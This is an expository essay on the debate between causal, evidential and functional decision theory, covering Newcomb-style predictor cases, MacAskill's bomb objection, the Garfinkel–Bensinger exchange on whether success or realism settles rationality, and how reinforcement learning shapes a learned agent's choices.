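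A machine that follows CDT reasons that the researcher is studying a copy whose behaviour it can't affect. If the copy would rewrite itself, the machine is safe whatever it does; if not, the researcher will release the virus, and the machine will be better off if it is able to pay. So it leaves itself as it is, and the researcher, who can follow the same reasoning, releases the virus. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that, under some models of the case, the machine would even pay $49 million to avoid the rewrite. A machine that follows the reasoning that later became FDT expects the copy to reach the same conclusion it does, so it rewrites itself, and the researcher has no reason to release the virus.

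The example shows that some followers of CDT, if they could change their decision theory, would adopt a mixed rule instead of FDT. This rule treats a prediction differently depending on whether the predictor's information dates from before or after the change. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this a strong reason to reject CDT, since they expect the correct theory to recommend its own use. Lewis could still answer that if the researcher already has a machine's original program, the machine never had the option of avoiding blackmail.

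FDT is also meant to outperform EDT, and the traditional example is the smoking lesion. Here smoking is harmless, but a lesion makes people enjoy smoking and nearly always gives them lung cancer, so smokers get cancer far more often than other people. An agent who doesn't know whether she has the lesion values smoking at $1,000 and avoiding cancer at $1,000,000. On the usual reading, EDT favours abstaining, because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. CDT and FDT favour smoking, because the lesion is not a prediction of her choice and she is equally likely to have it whatever her decision procedure outputs.

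Yudkowsky argued that the smoking lesion differs from Newcomb's problem. A follower of CDT would gladly commit himself to taking one box if he could do so before the prediction, but he would refuse to commit himself to not smoking, however early he got the chance, because it would not improve his health. Yudkowsky and Soares also think the smoking lesion is a confused example. If everyone followed EDT, nobody would smoke, and the correlation that worries the agent would not exist. And an agent who notices her own craving has already learnt whatever she could learn from her choice, which was Eells's point about Newcomb's problem.

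Soares and Fallenstein have a cleaner case against EDT. An investor thinks there is a 0.4 per cent chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher finds out whether the scandal is real and predicts whether the investor would pay if asked for $100 million. He sends the request if there is no scandal and the investor would pay, or if there is a scandal and the investor would refuse. The request explains all this. An investor that follows EDT reasons that paying would mean there is no scandal, and pays. Investors who pay lose 0.996 · $100 million + 0.004 · $150 million = $100.2 million on average. Investors who refuse lose only 0.004 · $150 million = $0.6 million, because paying has no effect on whether there is a scandal. Self-knowledge does not help here, since even an investor that knows it follows EDT will pay.

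### Decision theory as an experiment

All these comparisons depend on what it means for one theory to do better than another. *Success-First Decision Theories* (Greene 2018) sets out to define this. Greene compares decision theorists to engineers when they invent theories and to scientists when they test them. His model is Thomas Schelling, who asked people in separate rooms to name heads or tails, with a prize for both if they matched. Standard game theory gives no reason to prefer either answer, and two people who choose at random match half the time. But a large majority say heads, and they do much better. Schelling concluded that the rule that works best is the rational one, whatever the reasoning behind it.

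Greene's thought experiments vary one thing and measure its effect on how well the agent achieves whatever is of value. He argues that one-boxers and two-boxers disagree about what to vary.

If the experiment varies the act, it has to hold fixed everything the act does not cause, including the contents of the opaque box, so taking both boxes yields $1,000 more. If it varies the decision theory, the subjects adopt their theories before the predictor forecasts their choices, and those whose theory favours taking one box end up far richer.

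Both experiments measure causal effects. Greene concludes that someone can favour taking one box without accepting EDT's formula, because the real disagreement is about whether to test acts or theories. Supporters of EDT can instead run an experiment that varies the act and lets the contents of the box vary with it. Greene calls this experiment nonstandard because it measures a correlation rather than an effect, but he doubts that EDT's supporters will mind.

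Most decision theorists judge a choice by the agent's beliefs, and it isn't clear how to experiment on beliefs that may be false. Greene answers this difficulty in three steps.

1. Describe the agent's beliefs in as much detail as the problem needs, including what she thinks causes what.
2. Construct a situation in which those beliefs are accurate, so that whatever she considers 90 per cent likely happens in 90 per cent of trials.
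3. Work out how well each act, or each theory, does on average over many such trials.

Greene notes that philosophers have done this all along. Nozick wrote only that the player has enormous confidence in the predictor. The claim that one-boxers end up rich follows only if that confidence is justified. The second step also ensures that the judge and the agent use the same information, which was one of the conditions for the two standards to agree in ordinary cases.

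The smoking lesion case shows how the method works. Greene's agent, Susan, believes that neither her choice nor her theory affects whether she has the lesion. The experimenter must therefore give the lesion to the same share of people in every group. Suppose the share is 20 per cent, and that cancer strikes 99 per cent of people with the lesion and 1 per cent of those without it. Then 0.2 · 99 + 0.8 · 1 = 20.6 per cent of people get cancer in both the group whose theory favours smoking and the group whose theory favours abstaining. The smokers enjoy themselves more, so abstaining is irrational. Greene thinks this is a better argument than an appeal to intuition. It won't convince someone who thinks that correlations alone should guide choice, because the experimenter, by controlling for the lesion, has removed its correlation with smoking.

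Greene also restricts which experiments count. In idealised decision theory, agents have unlimited time and brainpower. In almost any experiment, the rewards must not depend on which theory an agent holds. If a demon kills everyone who follows CDT, that is not evidence against CDT, just as poisoning the patients who take a flu drug doesn't show that the drug is ineffective. Newcomb's problem meets this condition because the predictor rewards anyone she expects to take one box, whatever their reason. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly call a problem "fair" if the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in that problem, and they know of no fair problem in which FDT does worse than a rival theory.

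The ban does not exclude every rigged game. Yudkowsky and Soares mention one that punishes anyone who makes the same choice as a particular copy of an FDT follower. The rule refers only to choices, but the follower who was copied always loses, while followers of other theories may win. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this game unfair but cannot yet define fairness in a way that excludes it. Greene suspects that no theory does best in every permitted experiment.

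Greene also departs from FDT by starting his experiment on theories at the point when an agent can first adopt one. If the predictor made the forecast before the agent was born, no theory the agent adopts can have influenced it. Greene says such a case tests whatever produced the agent, not the agent's own rationality. A follower of FDT would take one box here too, because the forecast still depends on what her procedure outputs.

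Greene tests theories because false beliefs, weak abilities and bad luck can all keep people from their goals, and it would be odd if rationality could too. Once the experimenter has removed the other obstacles, the people who do best should be the most rational. But a two-boxer can accept every result of the experiment and still say, as Parfit did, that rationality is sometimes an obstacle. Greene recognises this, and advises such people to admit that rational agents end up worse off and not to blame a predictor who rewards irrationality.

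### Whether faring well is the right test

Schwarz rejects success as a test of decision theories. He imagines someone who can escape ruin by making a single $1 payment to a blackmailer. The blackmailer is extremely reliable, though not infallible, at avoiding people who would refuse, and the victim is sure he will never be in a similar situation again. Schwarz thinks it would be insane not to pay. If ruin costs the victim $1,000,000, FDT favours refusing whenever the chance that the blackmailer would wrongly target a refuser is below one in a million. The argument for refusing is that people who refuse rarely face blackmail, but this victim is already being blackmailed and cannot choose to avoid it. Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

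Schwarz also disputes that followers of FDT do better. Among people who have received the demand, those who pay end up $999,999 better off than those who refuse. Followers of FDT do better only if the comparison takes into account that they receive fewer demands. Schwarz accepts that this matters to an engineer building an agent to do well over its lifetime, but even then the best design depends on the environment. He prefers to test a theory by how well it does over a wide range of decision problems, no matter how the agent came to face them, though he doesn't claim he can prove this test is better. Like Chloe's test, it ignores how an agent's way of choosing affects the opportunities she gets.

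An engineer could also get many of the same benefits by changing what the agent wants. Under CDT, a victim who would rather be ruined than give in has a reason to refuse, and a blackmailer who knows this will leave him alone. In the twin dilemma, suppose the agent values her twin's winnings as much as her own. If the twin cooperates, the pair gets $2,000,000 if she cooperates and $1,001,000 if she defects. If the twin defects, the pair gets $1,001,000 if she cooperates and $2,000 if she defects. Cooperating is now better in both cases, so CDT favours it. This weakens the argument that evolution or a good designer would have to favour something like FDT. Changing the agent's wants is less helpful to a person who cares only about her own money and wants to know how to get it, since instrumental rationality takes her ends as given.

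Schwarz's Procreation case is meant to show that followers of FDT can do worse by any reasonable measure. A man is deciding whether to have children. He knows they would make his life miserable, though he would rather live miserably than never have existed. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT favoured staying childless, his father would probably have had no children, and the man would not exist. FDT therefore favours having children, so if the man follows it, he has them and is miserable. A follower of CDT considers only what his choice can affect, so he stays childless and has a much better life.

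Some of Schwarz's readers objected that the story is impossible, because a father with the same preferences and the same theory would not have had children unless his own existence had been at stake too, and so on back through the generations. Schwarz replied that the man only needs reason to believe that his father faced the same choice. Followers of CDT and EDT can easily handle such a belief, whether or not it is true. But this reply weakens the story as an objection to Yudkowsky and Soares, who claim superiority for their theory only where the agent's beliefs are accurate.

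Another reader complained that the comparison is unfair, because the follower of CDT faces an easier problem in which his existence doesn't depend on his theory. The complaint has some merit, but two-boxers say the same about Newcomb's problem, where followers of CDT usually find an empty box. A defender of FDT who makes this complaint about Procreation can hardly dismiss it when Lewis makes it about Newcomb's problem. Greene's version of the success test avoids the problem, because no theory that the man adopts can influence whether his father had him. Greene's experiment would therefore favour staying childless.

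### A bomb in plain view

In 2019 the philosopher William MacAskill published a critique of FDT with a starker example. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a visible bomb that will certainly burn him to death if he takes that box. The right box is empty, and taking it costs $100. A predictor who died long ago ran a simulation of the agent to find out which box he would take. She put the bomb in the left box if and only if she predicted that he would take the right one, and she left a note saying so. Her error rate is one in a trillion trillion. The agent is the last person in the universe, so he has no reputation to protect, and he will never face another prediction.

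Followers of CDT and EDT pay the $100 and live. A follower of FDT reasons that if his decision procedure outputs "left" on seeing the bomb, then the simulation almost certainly did too, and the left box is empty. So he takes the left box, even though he can see the bomb in it, and burns to death.

To calculate what this policy costs before the prediction, suppose the agent would give up $10 million to avoid death.

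| What the agent does if he sees the bomb | Chance that he sees it | Loss if he does | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the left box | 10⁻²⁴ | $10,000,000 | $10⁻¹⁷ |
| Takes the right box | Almost 1 | $100 | Almost $100 |

Taking the left box is about ten billion billion times cheaper on average than taking the right box. If ten billion people each faced the problem once a day and took the left box, someone would die about once in 270 billion years, roughly twenty times the age of the universe. Taking the right box would be the cheaper policy only if the predictor erred more than about once in 100,000 cases or the agent valued his life at more than $10²⁶. But once he has seen the bomb, taking the left box means losing his life, which he values at $10 million, while taking the right box means losing $100.

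The verdict also requires a great deal of trust in the predictor. Suppose the agent had initially thought there was a 1 in 10,000 chance that the predictor did not simulate anyone and placed the bomb by tossing a coin. The policy of taking the left box would then cost 0.0001 · ½ · $10,000,000 = $500 on average, and FDT would favour paying the $100. Real agents could seldom rule out such a possibility, so the example is unrealistic, but that doesn't help FDT with the case as MacAskill describes it.

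The objection relies on the principle that an agent who knows exactly what each available act will bring should not choose one that is worse for him than another. A follower of FDT violates this principle when he takes the bomb, refuses to pay $1 to escape ruin, or leaves $1,000 in a transparent box. Followers of CDT and EDT obey it in all three cases.

Abram Demski, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied that we have to judge a decision problem together with the process that puts agents into it. MacAskill starts after the predictor has made a one-in-a-trillion-trillion mistake and asks how the agent does from there. Over the whole process, almost every follower of FDT finds two empty boxes and keeps his $100, while almost every follower of CDT finds a bomb and has to pay the $100.

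Demski's reply succeeds as a defence of FDT's record. If long-run success is the test, we cannot count only the one agent in a trillion trillion who burns, just as we could not judge Ann's bet by looking only at people who lost it. The reply also explains why the two standards differ here, since an agent who is willing to take the bomb almost never sees one. But Demski assumes that an agent who sees the bomb should still give weight to the far more common cases without one. MacAskill argues that those cases no longer matter to the agent, who knows where the bomb is, whereas Ann did not know how the coin would land.

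Rob Bensinger, also of the institute, criticised the principle itself. He argued that an agent who never knowingly makes things worse will give in to blackmailers who can predict this, and will find bombs where other agents find empty boxes. Even on CDT's own formula, such an agent would expect to gain if he could change how he chooses before the next predictor examined him, so he would want to stop following the principle because following it makes things worse.

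Bensinger is right about predictions that have not yet been made. CDT itself favours the change in those cases, as Soares and Fallenstein showed with the machine that expects to meet its copy. For the man with the bomb, the change comes too late because the predictor is long dead. A follower of CDT who could rewrite himself now would still make sure that he took the right-hand box. To reach FDT's verdict, Bensinger must also assume that a principle cannot be correct if those who follow it would wish to change it. Yudkowsky and Soares assume this, but Parfit had rejected it. On his view, the man would have had good reason to become someone who takes the left-hand box, but taking it would still be irrational.

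## Whether there is a fact about what an agent should do (from 2018)

Bensinger and Parfit disagree about whether a principle can be correct if its followers have good reason to abandon it. Both sides agree on how much money the followers end up with, so the amounts can't settle the question. In November 2019, Bensinger debated it at length with Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, in comments on the Effective Altruism Forum. They began with the differences between academic decision theorists and supporters of FDT, and soon turned to whether any criterion of rational choice could be true.

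### Criteria and procedures with the same names

Garfinkel suspected that the two camps meant different things by "decision theory", so he used the letters R and P to distinguish the meanings. R_CDT is a criterion, the claim that a decision is rational only if it would cause the largest expected increase in value. P_CDT is the procedure of taking only actions that meet this criterion.

A person can believe R_CDT without wanting anyone to use P_CDT. R_CDT implies that turning an agent into a one-boxer before the prediction is rational, and that the agent will then act irrationally when it leaves the $1,000 behind.

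Garfinkel's third label, R_UDT, comes from Wei Dai's updateless decision theory. It is the claim that an action is rational only if the procedure with the highest expected value, if followed consistently over the agent's lifetime, would have chosen it. By this criterion, leaving $1,000 in a transparent box is rational. Garfinkel thought Greene's success-first approach amounted to something like R_UDT. If so, it contradicts R_CDT, because both are claims about which acts are rational. The matching procedure, P_UDT, is not a claim, so it does not contradict anything.

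In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), MacAskill objects that Yudkowsky and Soares blur the distinction between decision procedures and criteria for acts. He collected the passages in which they claim that FDT gets more utility and found several different measures. Some passages are about how well "FDT agents" do, some about the average result of facing a dilemma repeatedly, and others about an undefined class of "fair" problems. One counts how the agent would do in worlds that her own observations rule out. Most often, Yudkowsky and Soares seem to mean the utility that an agent running the theory would get over its lifetime. That measure tests decision procedures, but philosophers propose CDT and EDT as criteria for acts, so MacAskill found it odd to compare the three as rivals.

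He added that none of the three would win a contest between procedures, because no human brain can do the calculations that any of them requires. The best procedure for a person would be a collection of rough rules, like a chess player's rule against bringing the queen out early, which helps win games but isn't part of the definition of winning. The best collection also depends on the world. If people burned followers of FDT at the stake, for example, a parent should hope that her daughter did not follow it.

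Bensinger answered that his side was mainly looking for a criterion too. He said Yudkowsky and Soares called their theory "functional" rather than "algorithmic" because it concerns which choice an agent makes in each situation, whatever steps lead to it. He added that philosophers describe procedures when a criterion is unclear. James Joyce and Frank Arntzenius, for example, proposed step-by-step methods of deliberation to work out what CDT recommends to the man Death is pursuing. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wanted to understand good reasoning, because they thought the strange behaviour of CDT and EDT showed that nobody yet did. They were not trying to choose a theory to install in an AI system.

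This is a good answer to the complaint that FDT belongs to a different subject, but it makes the argument from success harder to make. If FDT is a criterion, the fact that people who use the matching procedure get rich does not by itself show that the criterion is true. Garfinkel set out the argument that Bensinger seemed to need.

1. Over their lifetimes, agents who use P_CDT get less than agents who use certain other procedures.
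2. Agents should use whichever procedure will get them the most.
3. So agents should not use P_CDT.
4. If agents should not use the procedure that matches a criterion, that criterion is false.
5. So R_CDT is false.

A believer in R_CDT can accept the first three steps. Garfinkel called step 4 "No Self-Effacement". Parfit had denied it, and Garfinkel could find no argument for it beyond intuition. He had a stronger intuition for "Don't Make Things Worse", his name for a principle much like the one MacAskill's bomb case relies on. No criterion can satisfy both principles, because anyone who expects to meet good predictors has reason to become someone who will sometimes knowingly make things worse.

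Garfinkel tested his intuitions on a variant of MacAskill's bomb case. A predictor puts a million dollars in a transparent box if he expects the player to open it, and a bomb if he does not. The predictor is wrong about once in a trillion times. Garfinkel thought it could be rational to take a pill beforehand that would make the player open the box whatever it contained. But he thought it would be deeply irrational for a player who then saw a bomb, and knew she could walk away to a long and happy life, to blow herself up. He saw nothing odd in holding both views.

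Bensinger replied that "Don't Make Things Worse" gives little support to R_CDT, because the procedure R_CDT recommends adopting breaks the principle too. Garfinkel answered that the principle was about acts, and that he had no comparable objection to adopting a policy that would later require bad acts. Another participant doubted that people's intuitions are that precise. It sounds just as obvious that a rational person would not do what definitely makes things worse, and this version of the principle conflicts with R_CDT if rational people take the pill. That weakens the appeal to intuition somewhat, but it is hard to interpret the judgement about the woman in front of the bomb as being about anything except her act.

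Seven years later, *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026), whose title refers to the website where many of FDT's supporters write, called the debate an impasse in which neither side will give up its intuitions. It discussed the common observation that the two sides are trying to do different things.

### What realism adds

One participant in the 2019 discussion asked Garfinkel why either CDT or UDT must be correct if everyone already agrees that CDT never makes things worse and that UDT is better as a general policy. The participant compared this with voting. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of ranking candidates from voters' preferences satisfies a short list of reasonable-looking conditions, and one can accept this without thinking that some method must be the true one.

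Garfinkel replied that when two supposed features of something turn out to be incompatible, people usually stop believing in one of the features, not in the thing itself. Someone who thinks a politician is both incompetent and successfully carrying out a cunning plan should drop one of these beliefs rather than doubt that the politician exists. The participant was unconvinced, with some reason, since we have other evidence that politicians exist, whereas the intuitive features of a correct criterion are most of the evidence that there is one.

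If normative realism is true of rationality, there is still a real question about which acts are rational. R_CDT might be correct, in which case an act can be reasonable even if it comes from a losing decision procedure. People may also be right to build agents that act irrationally, because building an agent is a separate act from anything the agent later does.

MacAskill proposed a view of this kind, which he called global CDT. It applies CDT's standard to everything people can evaluate, including acts, rules and characters. Defecting in a prisoner's dilemma may then be the right act even though a cooperator is the right sort of person to be, for instance because others can recognise cooperators and will offer them better opportunities. MacAskill disliked the phrase "rational irrationality" because it suggests that the same thing is both rational and irrational.

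Realism does not by itself favour CDT, because the realist only has to hold that one answer is right whatever anyone thinks about it. R_UDT might be the true criterion, in which case the rational act is by definition the one the most successful procedure would choose.

The realism Garfinkel mainly had in mind holds that "rational" cannot be defined in other terms. Parfit held this view about reasons. Defining a fact that "gives a reason" as one that "counts in favour" of something is circular, because the two phrases mean roughly the same thing. Garfinkel supported the view by considering definitions of a rational choice that avoid such terms and finding fault with each.

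- *The choice that wins.* A $1 lottery ticket has a one-in-a-billion chance of paying slightly more than a billion dollars. Someone who values every dollar equally maximises expected winnings by buying it, but will almost certainly lose.
- *The choice that fits the axioms of expected utility.* Buying the ticket and refusing it both fit the axioms, given suitable utilities. And if "rational" just means "fits the axioms", the claim that it is rational to follow the axioms becomes empty.
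- *The choice that maximises expected winnings.* The claim that it is rational to maximise expected winnings is now empty. Yet people do wonder whether to hand over their wallet to a stranger who promises an astronomical reward, when the tiny chance that he is honest makes the expected winnings enormous. They don't seem to be wondering about a tautology.

The philosopher G. E. Moore argued in much the same way about goodness in 1903. A well-known weakness of his argument is that people can sensibly wonder whether two things are the same even when they are, as they once could about water and H₂O. Similarly, one of the definitions might identify what rationality is even if none of them captures what people mean by "rational."

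Some realists identify normative facts with natural ones. In "Moral Realism" (1986), Peter Railton described Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated or that milk will make him feel worse. If he fully understood his condition, he would want himself, in his actual state, to drink clear fluids. Railton identified what is good for a person with what a fully informed version of that person would want his actual self to want. What is good for Lonnie depends on what he is like, as his nutritional needs do, but not on anyone's opinion about what is good for him.

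A realist of this kind could say that rationality is whatever makes agents succeed. "Reasonable" would then reduce to success, and realism would still be true. But she would have to say which natural fact she meant. One is that an act can be expected to cause the best result, and another is that agents who use a certain procedure do best on average. People learned the word "rational" in ordinary cases, where the two nearly always go together, so their usage may not determine which one the word refers to.

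Bensinger asked how anyone could detect an irreducible fact about rationality, since human brains did not evolve a sense for it. He imagined aliens who disagree with each other. If they disagree about the number of protons in a carbon atom or whether pawns can move backwards, we can examine carbon or look up the rules of chess. If they disagree about whether suffering is good in itself, we can at least find out what each of them values. He argued that the principle "Don't Make Things Worse" must likewise get its importance from somewhere. He doubted that people care about it enough for its own sake to outweigh the other things they want, and he denied that following it helps them get those things. He was willing to accept "from somewhere, but I don't know where yet" as a temporary answer.

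Bensinger also suggested how talk of reasons could arise without any special facts. A robot that tests hypotheses and pursues a goal would find it useful to have a word for the way an observation supports a hypothesis or a probability favours an action. If two robots cooperated, they would also use the word for their joint goal. He thought that this would capture much of what people mean by "a reason".

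Garfinkel conceded that the objections about how we could know irreducible facts were strong, and he did not claim that realism was probably right. His main point was that we should believe philosophers when they insist that by "rational" they do not mean "what an agent that tends to win would do", even if their question turns out to have no answer.

If normative anti-realism is true, there is no fact about what an agent should do. It does not follow that "reasonable" reduces to success, because no fact would then make either R_CDT or R_UDT correct. Allan Gibbard, who defended two-boxing with William Harper, later developed an anti-realist account of rationality. His *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990) argues that to call an act rational is to express one's acceptance of norms that permit it. A person can accept norms that permit taking both boxes without thinking that any independent fact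 makes them correct. Another person may accept norms only for their results, and she will use "reasonable" to mean something close to "successful".

If anti-realism is true, a critic can't say that the two-boxer has overlooked a fact about rationality, and has to appeal to something the two-boxer already accepts. Bensinger's best argument does this. He said that anyone who cares about anything in life more than about which ritual she uses to make decisions should prefer FDT. Most two-boxers do care about other things more, but they can still reply that, once the boxes are in front of them, taking both gets them more of those things.

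Surveys of philosophers show no consensus on Newcomb's problem. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, which David Bourget and David Chalmers ran, about 39 per cent of respondents accepted or leaned towards taking two boxes and 31 per cent one box. In the 2009 survey, about 60 per cent of the few dozen decision theorists who answered favoured two boxes, though people who already find CDT convincing may be more likely to specialise in decision theory. In 2020, about 62 per cent of respondents favoured moral realism and 26 per cent opposed it. That question was about morality, and someone may think there are facts about how to pursue an end but none about which ends to have.

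### Whether success is a neutral standard

Caspar Oesterheld argued in 2018 that nobody has a neutral measure of performance for comparing CDT with EDT. Two chess programs can be compared in a match because their programmers agree on what counts as winning. Followers of CDT and EDT agree on what a dollar is worth, but each side compares winnings in a way that assumes its own theory, as in the argument over riches.

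*Decision Theory Anti-realism* (2018) argues from a similar doubt that there is no fact about which decision theory is best, and compares the dispute to one over the best programming language. It begins with "Floating Decision Theory", which agrees with CDT except that it tells a person who has fallen off the Empire State Building to float gently to the ground. Floating would be better than falling, but this does not count in the theory's favour, because the person can't float. Newcomb's problem is less absurd but raises a similar difficulty, since it treats the player as free to take either option while assuming that the predictor could already tell which one she would take.

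Judging which theory does better therefore requires imagining something being different, and the post lists eight versions of the question. If a miracle overrides the player's nature at the moment of choice, the predictor could not have foreseen it, so taking both boxes brings $1,000 more. If we instead compare people who in fact take one box with people who in fact take two, the one-boxers are far richer. We could also compare agents who consciously apply each theory, imagine a miracle at the moment someone writes an agent's program, or compare programmers who believe each theory. That last comparison might show no difference in Newcomb's problem, because a programmer who believes R_CDT has every reason to write a one-boxing program if she can do so before the prediction. The post concludes that once people specify which comparison they mean, the answer follows and they have nothing left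 to debate.

One reader objected that people could have said the same about physical materials before modern chemistry. Cooks, metalworkers and alchemists each had their own ways of classifying substances, and it might have seemed that none was best. Then chemists found one that was far more accurate and useful than the rest. Decision theory has already made similar progress with probability theory and expected utility, and it may do so again. Another reader answered that chemists could show their progress by making useful materials, whereas most people who argue about decision theory have not said what a good theory is supposed to produce. That seems right about the dispute over Newcomb's problem, and it suggests that supporters of the success view should first state what a decision theory is for.

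In 2022, Sylvester Kollin raised a different problem for comparisons with FDT. He separates three questions that a decision theory must answer: whether the agent chooses from her current standpoint or from the one she had before learning what she now knows, whether she considers what her choice causes or what it is evidence for, and whether she is a particular physical thing or an algorithm that several physical things may run. In this scheme, FDT is a version of CDT that takes the earlier standpoint and treats the agent as an algorithm.

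Kollin argues that only the last difference matters in the twin prisoner's dilemma. A follower of FDT cooperates because she counts her twin's choice as her own. To show that this cooperation proves little, he invents "genetic decision theory", which counts all people with the same genes as one agent. Identical twins who follow it also cooperate and get $1,000,000 each, but nobody would conclude that a person is the same agent as her identical twin. Kollin concludes that we should first decide what an agent is, and only then compare theories that share that definition.

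A critic replied that genetic decision theory is false, because identical twins often choose differently, and a twin who followed it would lose to one who did not. Kollin accepted this but said it supported his point, since the critic was testing a claim about what agents are without measuring anyone's winnings. But his argument does not make the winnings incomparable. We can count the money in each twin's room without deciding whether the rooms contain one agent or two, and two followers of FDT will have more of it than two followers of CDT. We cannot tell from the money whether either twin, choosing alone, had the option of making both twins richer.

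In *Winning isn't enough* (2024), Jesse Clifton and Anthony DiGiovanni, who work on AI safety, argue more broadly that "winning" gives little guidance on how to form beliefs or make decisions. They consider four things "winning" could mean.

Acting reasonably might mean avoiding dominated strategies, or never following a plan that is certain to turn out worse than another. The usual theorems, like Savage's, do not determine which probabilities such a person must have, or require her to calculate with any. The man who is sure that he will draw the rarer colour from Peirce's packs can pass this test. So can a person who uses ranges of probability instead of exact figures, if she chooses with some care among the plans open to her under those ranges.

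Winning might also mean good performance in the long run. Some learning methods provably approach the best possible results if the learner can keep trying strategies and see how each turns out. But people often cannot recover from a bad trial, and they may never observe the result that matters to them. Clifton and DiGiovanni give the example of trying to prevent a catastrophe from advanced AI. Nobody can repeat that attempt many times to see how often it works, just as Peirce's man cannot repeat his single draw.

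A third meaning is having worked well in the past. Past success is useful only if whatever produced it will also operate in the new case. Trusting one's gut may work for judging people and fail for picking shares, and psychology helps explain why. But we need a reason to believe that the same causes are at work, and if that reason is again that such beliefs have worked well before, we need a further reason to rely on their past success.

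Finally, people sometimes say that a theory wins when it recommends what already seemed right to them. Clifton and DiGiovanni suggest that this happens when someone prefers CDT to EDT because not paying the researcher in Soares and Fallenstein's scandal case "wins". If consequences are what matter, the intuition that an act is right does not measure how well the theory performs.

They conclude that people also need some principles that they adopt for reasons other than the results, such as Occam's razor, the preference for simpler hypotheses. They add that this does not require realism, because someone who thinks that no principle is objectively true can still reflect on which ones she finds most compelling, as she can in ethics.

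### The best reply for the success view

A supporter of the success view can accept most of this and still point to one standpoint from which the rival theories agree. Suppose an agent's policy is in place before anyone predicts it or copies the agent. Adopting the policy then causes whatever the predictors later do, so the causal and the evidential formula give the same value for it:

V(π) = Σ P(w | policy π from the start) · U(w)

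where the sum runs over every way w that things might go. Demski used a measure of this kind when he commented on MacAskill's critique. By "gets the most utility" he meant the highest expected value according to the probabilities that hold at the start of the problem.

MacAskill objected that such a measure ignores what people learn. Suppose someone expects to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, then tries both and finds that she prefers hummus. Her original probabilities seem to favour avocado. Demski answered that the measure applies to policies, and a policy can respond to what the agent finds out. If she began 60 per cent confident that she would prefer avocado, always choosing avocado has a 60 per cent chance of giving her what she prefers, while choosing whichever she turns out to prefer is certain to. The second policy is better even by her original probabilities. The two approaches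 differ only where the policy affects what the agent will see, as it does with the bomb.

One of Kollin's readers suggested running a tournament in a simulated world where agents keep meeting Newcomb-style predictors, police who want to pin a crime on them, and drivers who might rescue them. The winner would depend on how often each situation came up, as other readers pointed out, but one can specify the frequencies. Suppose that in some games a predictor who is right 90 per cent of the time decides whether to fill the opaque box, that in the others a coin toss determines this, and that players can't tell which kind of game they are in. One-boxers average $900,000 in the predictor's games and $500,000 in the coin-toss games. Two-boxers average $101,000 and $501,000. One-boxers do better overall as long as the predictor decides in more than one game in 800. Followers of CDT and EDT who could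 choose a policy before the tournament would agree with this calculation.

So success can be a neutral standard for choosing policies in advance, given a description of the environment. People still dispute whether someone who has already seen the bomb has any reason to follow a policy chosen that way. According to one participant in the 2019 discussion, this person cared beforehand about both the cases in which she would find a bomb and the cases in which she would not, but after seeing it she no longer cares about the cases without one. If she still cared about all of them equally, she would have a reason to stick to the policy.

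This resembles Peirce's appeal to an unlimited community, except that the others here are only versions of the agent who might have existed. Defenders of the success view then need to explain why she must keep caring about them. Instrumental rationality takes her ends as given, so it is hard to see how it could require that concern.

### Whether rival criteria recommend different agents

Garfinkel doubted that the choice between R_CDT and R_UDT made much practical difference to the design of AI systems. Both seem to recommend building systems that take one box, even when the boxes are transparent. Both also recommend that someone who builds twins and wants both to do well should make them cooperate. The builder's decision causes both twins' behaviour, so she can choose whether the pair gets $2,000,000 or $2,000.

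He noticed an exception himself. Suppose R_CDT is true and a person is born as one of the twins. Changing how she chooses won't change how her sister chooses, so it is rational for her to commit to defecting. Under the same criterion, then, the designer should choose cooperation but the twin should defect.

Designers can be in the twin's position too. Suppose two designers reason in exactly the same way. Each builds an agent to play a prisoner's dilemma against the other's agent, and each cares only about her own agent's winnings. The agents cannot inspect each other's programs. Whatever the other designer builds, a defector will win $1,000 more than a cooperator, so designers who follow R_CDT both build defectors, which win $1,000 each. If they follow FDT, they both build cooperators, which win $1,000,000 each.

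R_UDT is ambiguous here because it refers to the procedure that "would have produced" the most value. Garfinkel noted that this could mean the value that adopting the procedure would cause or the value that adopting it would be evidence for. He thought the ambiguity mattered little to his argument about self-effacement, but what the two designers should build depends on it.

The criteria also diverge if the prediction comes before the design. Suppose a predictor has studied a designer and already filled an opaque box if and only if he expected her to build a one-boxing agent. Her agent will then choose on her behalf. Under R_CDT, she should now build a two-boxer, because the contents of the box are fixed and her agent will bring back $1,000 more. Under EDT and FDT, she should build a one-boxer. This is Newcomb's problem with the designer in the player's place. It is much like the case of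 the machine whose original program the blackmailer already has.

In each of these cases, something the designer cares about is correlated with her decision but not caused by it. Garfinkel's claim therefore holds for a designer who acts before any relevant copying or predicting and whose decision is not correlated with anyone else's.

Garfinkel and Bensinger disagreed about how far the exceptions extend. Bensinger described ten people who reason alike. Each can either stay at home and watch a film or vote, and if all ten vote, everyone gains more than they would from the film. Followers of FDT all vote. Bensinger thought that a woman who gave up CDT at twenty, on CDT's own advice, would join them only to the extent that their shared ways of thinking had developed after she turned twenty. He considered this cut-off arbitrary. Garfinkel replied that she would ignore the resemblance altogether,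 because changing herself would not change the others.

Garfinkel seems to be right about this case. Copies made of her later will inherit the change, and predictors who study her later will take it into account, but her friends will do neither unless they notice the change and respond. So R_CDT and FDT recommend different agents more often than Bensinger's example suggested, since the exceptions include people who merely think alike.

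## What training rewards in a learned agent (2016 to 2026)

The designers in Garfinkel's argument choose how their agent will decide. Developers of modern AI systems rarely have that much control. They set up a training process that adjusts a program according to its results. This produces a learned agent, one whose decision procedure comes from training rather than from a programmer. Whether such an agent takes one box or two depends largely on what the training process compares.

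In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a number called a reward, and changes so that well-rewarded acts become more likely. Many methods keep an estimate of the average reward for each act. In a problem with only one situation, the program takes act a, receives reward r, and updates its estimate Q(a) as follows:

Q(a) ← Q(a) + α · [r − Q(a)]

The learning rate α lies between 0 and 1. If the estimate for an act is $500,000, α is 0.1 and the act brings $1,000,000, the estimate rises to $550,000. The program usually picks the act with the highest estimate, but it sometimes tries another, because otherwise it might never correct a wrong estimate. Researchers call this exploration.

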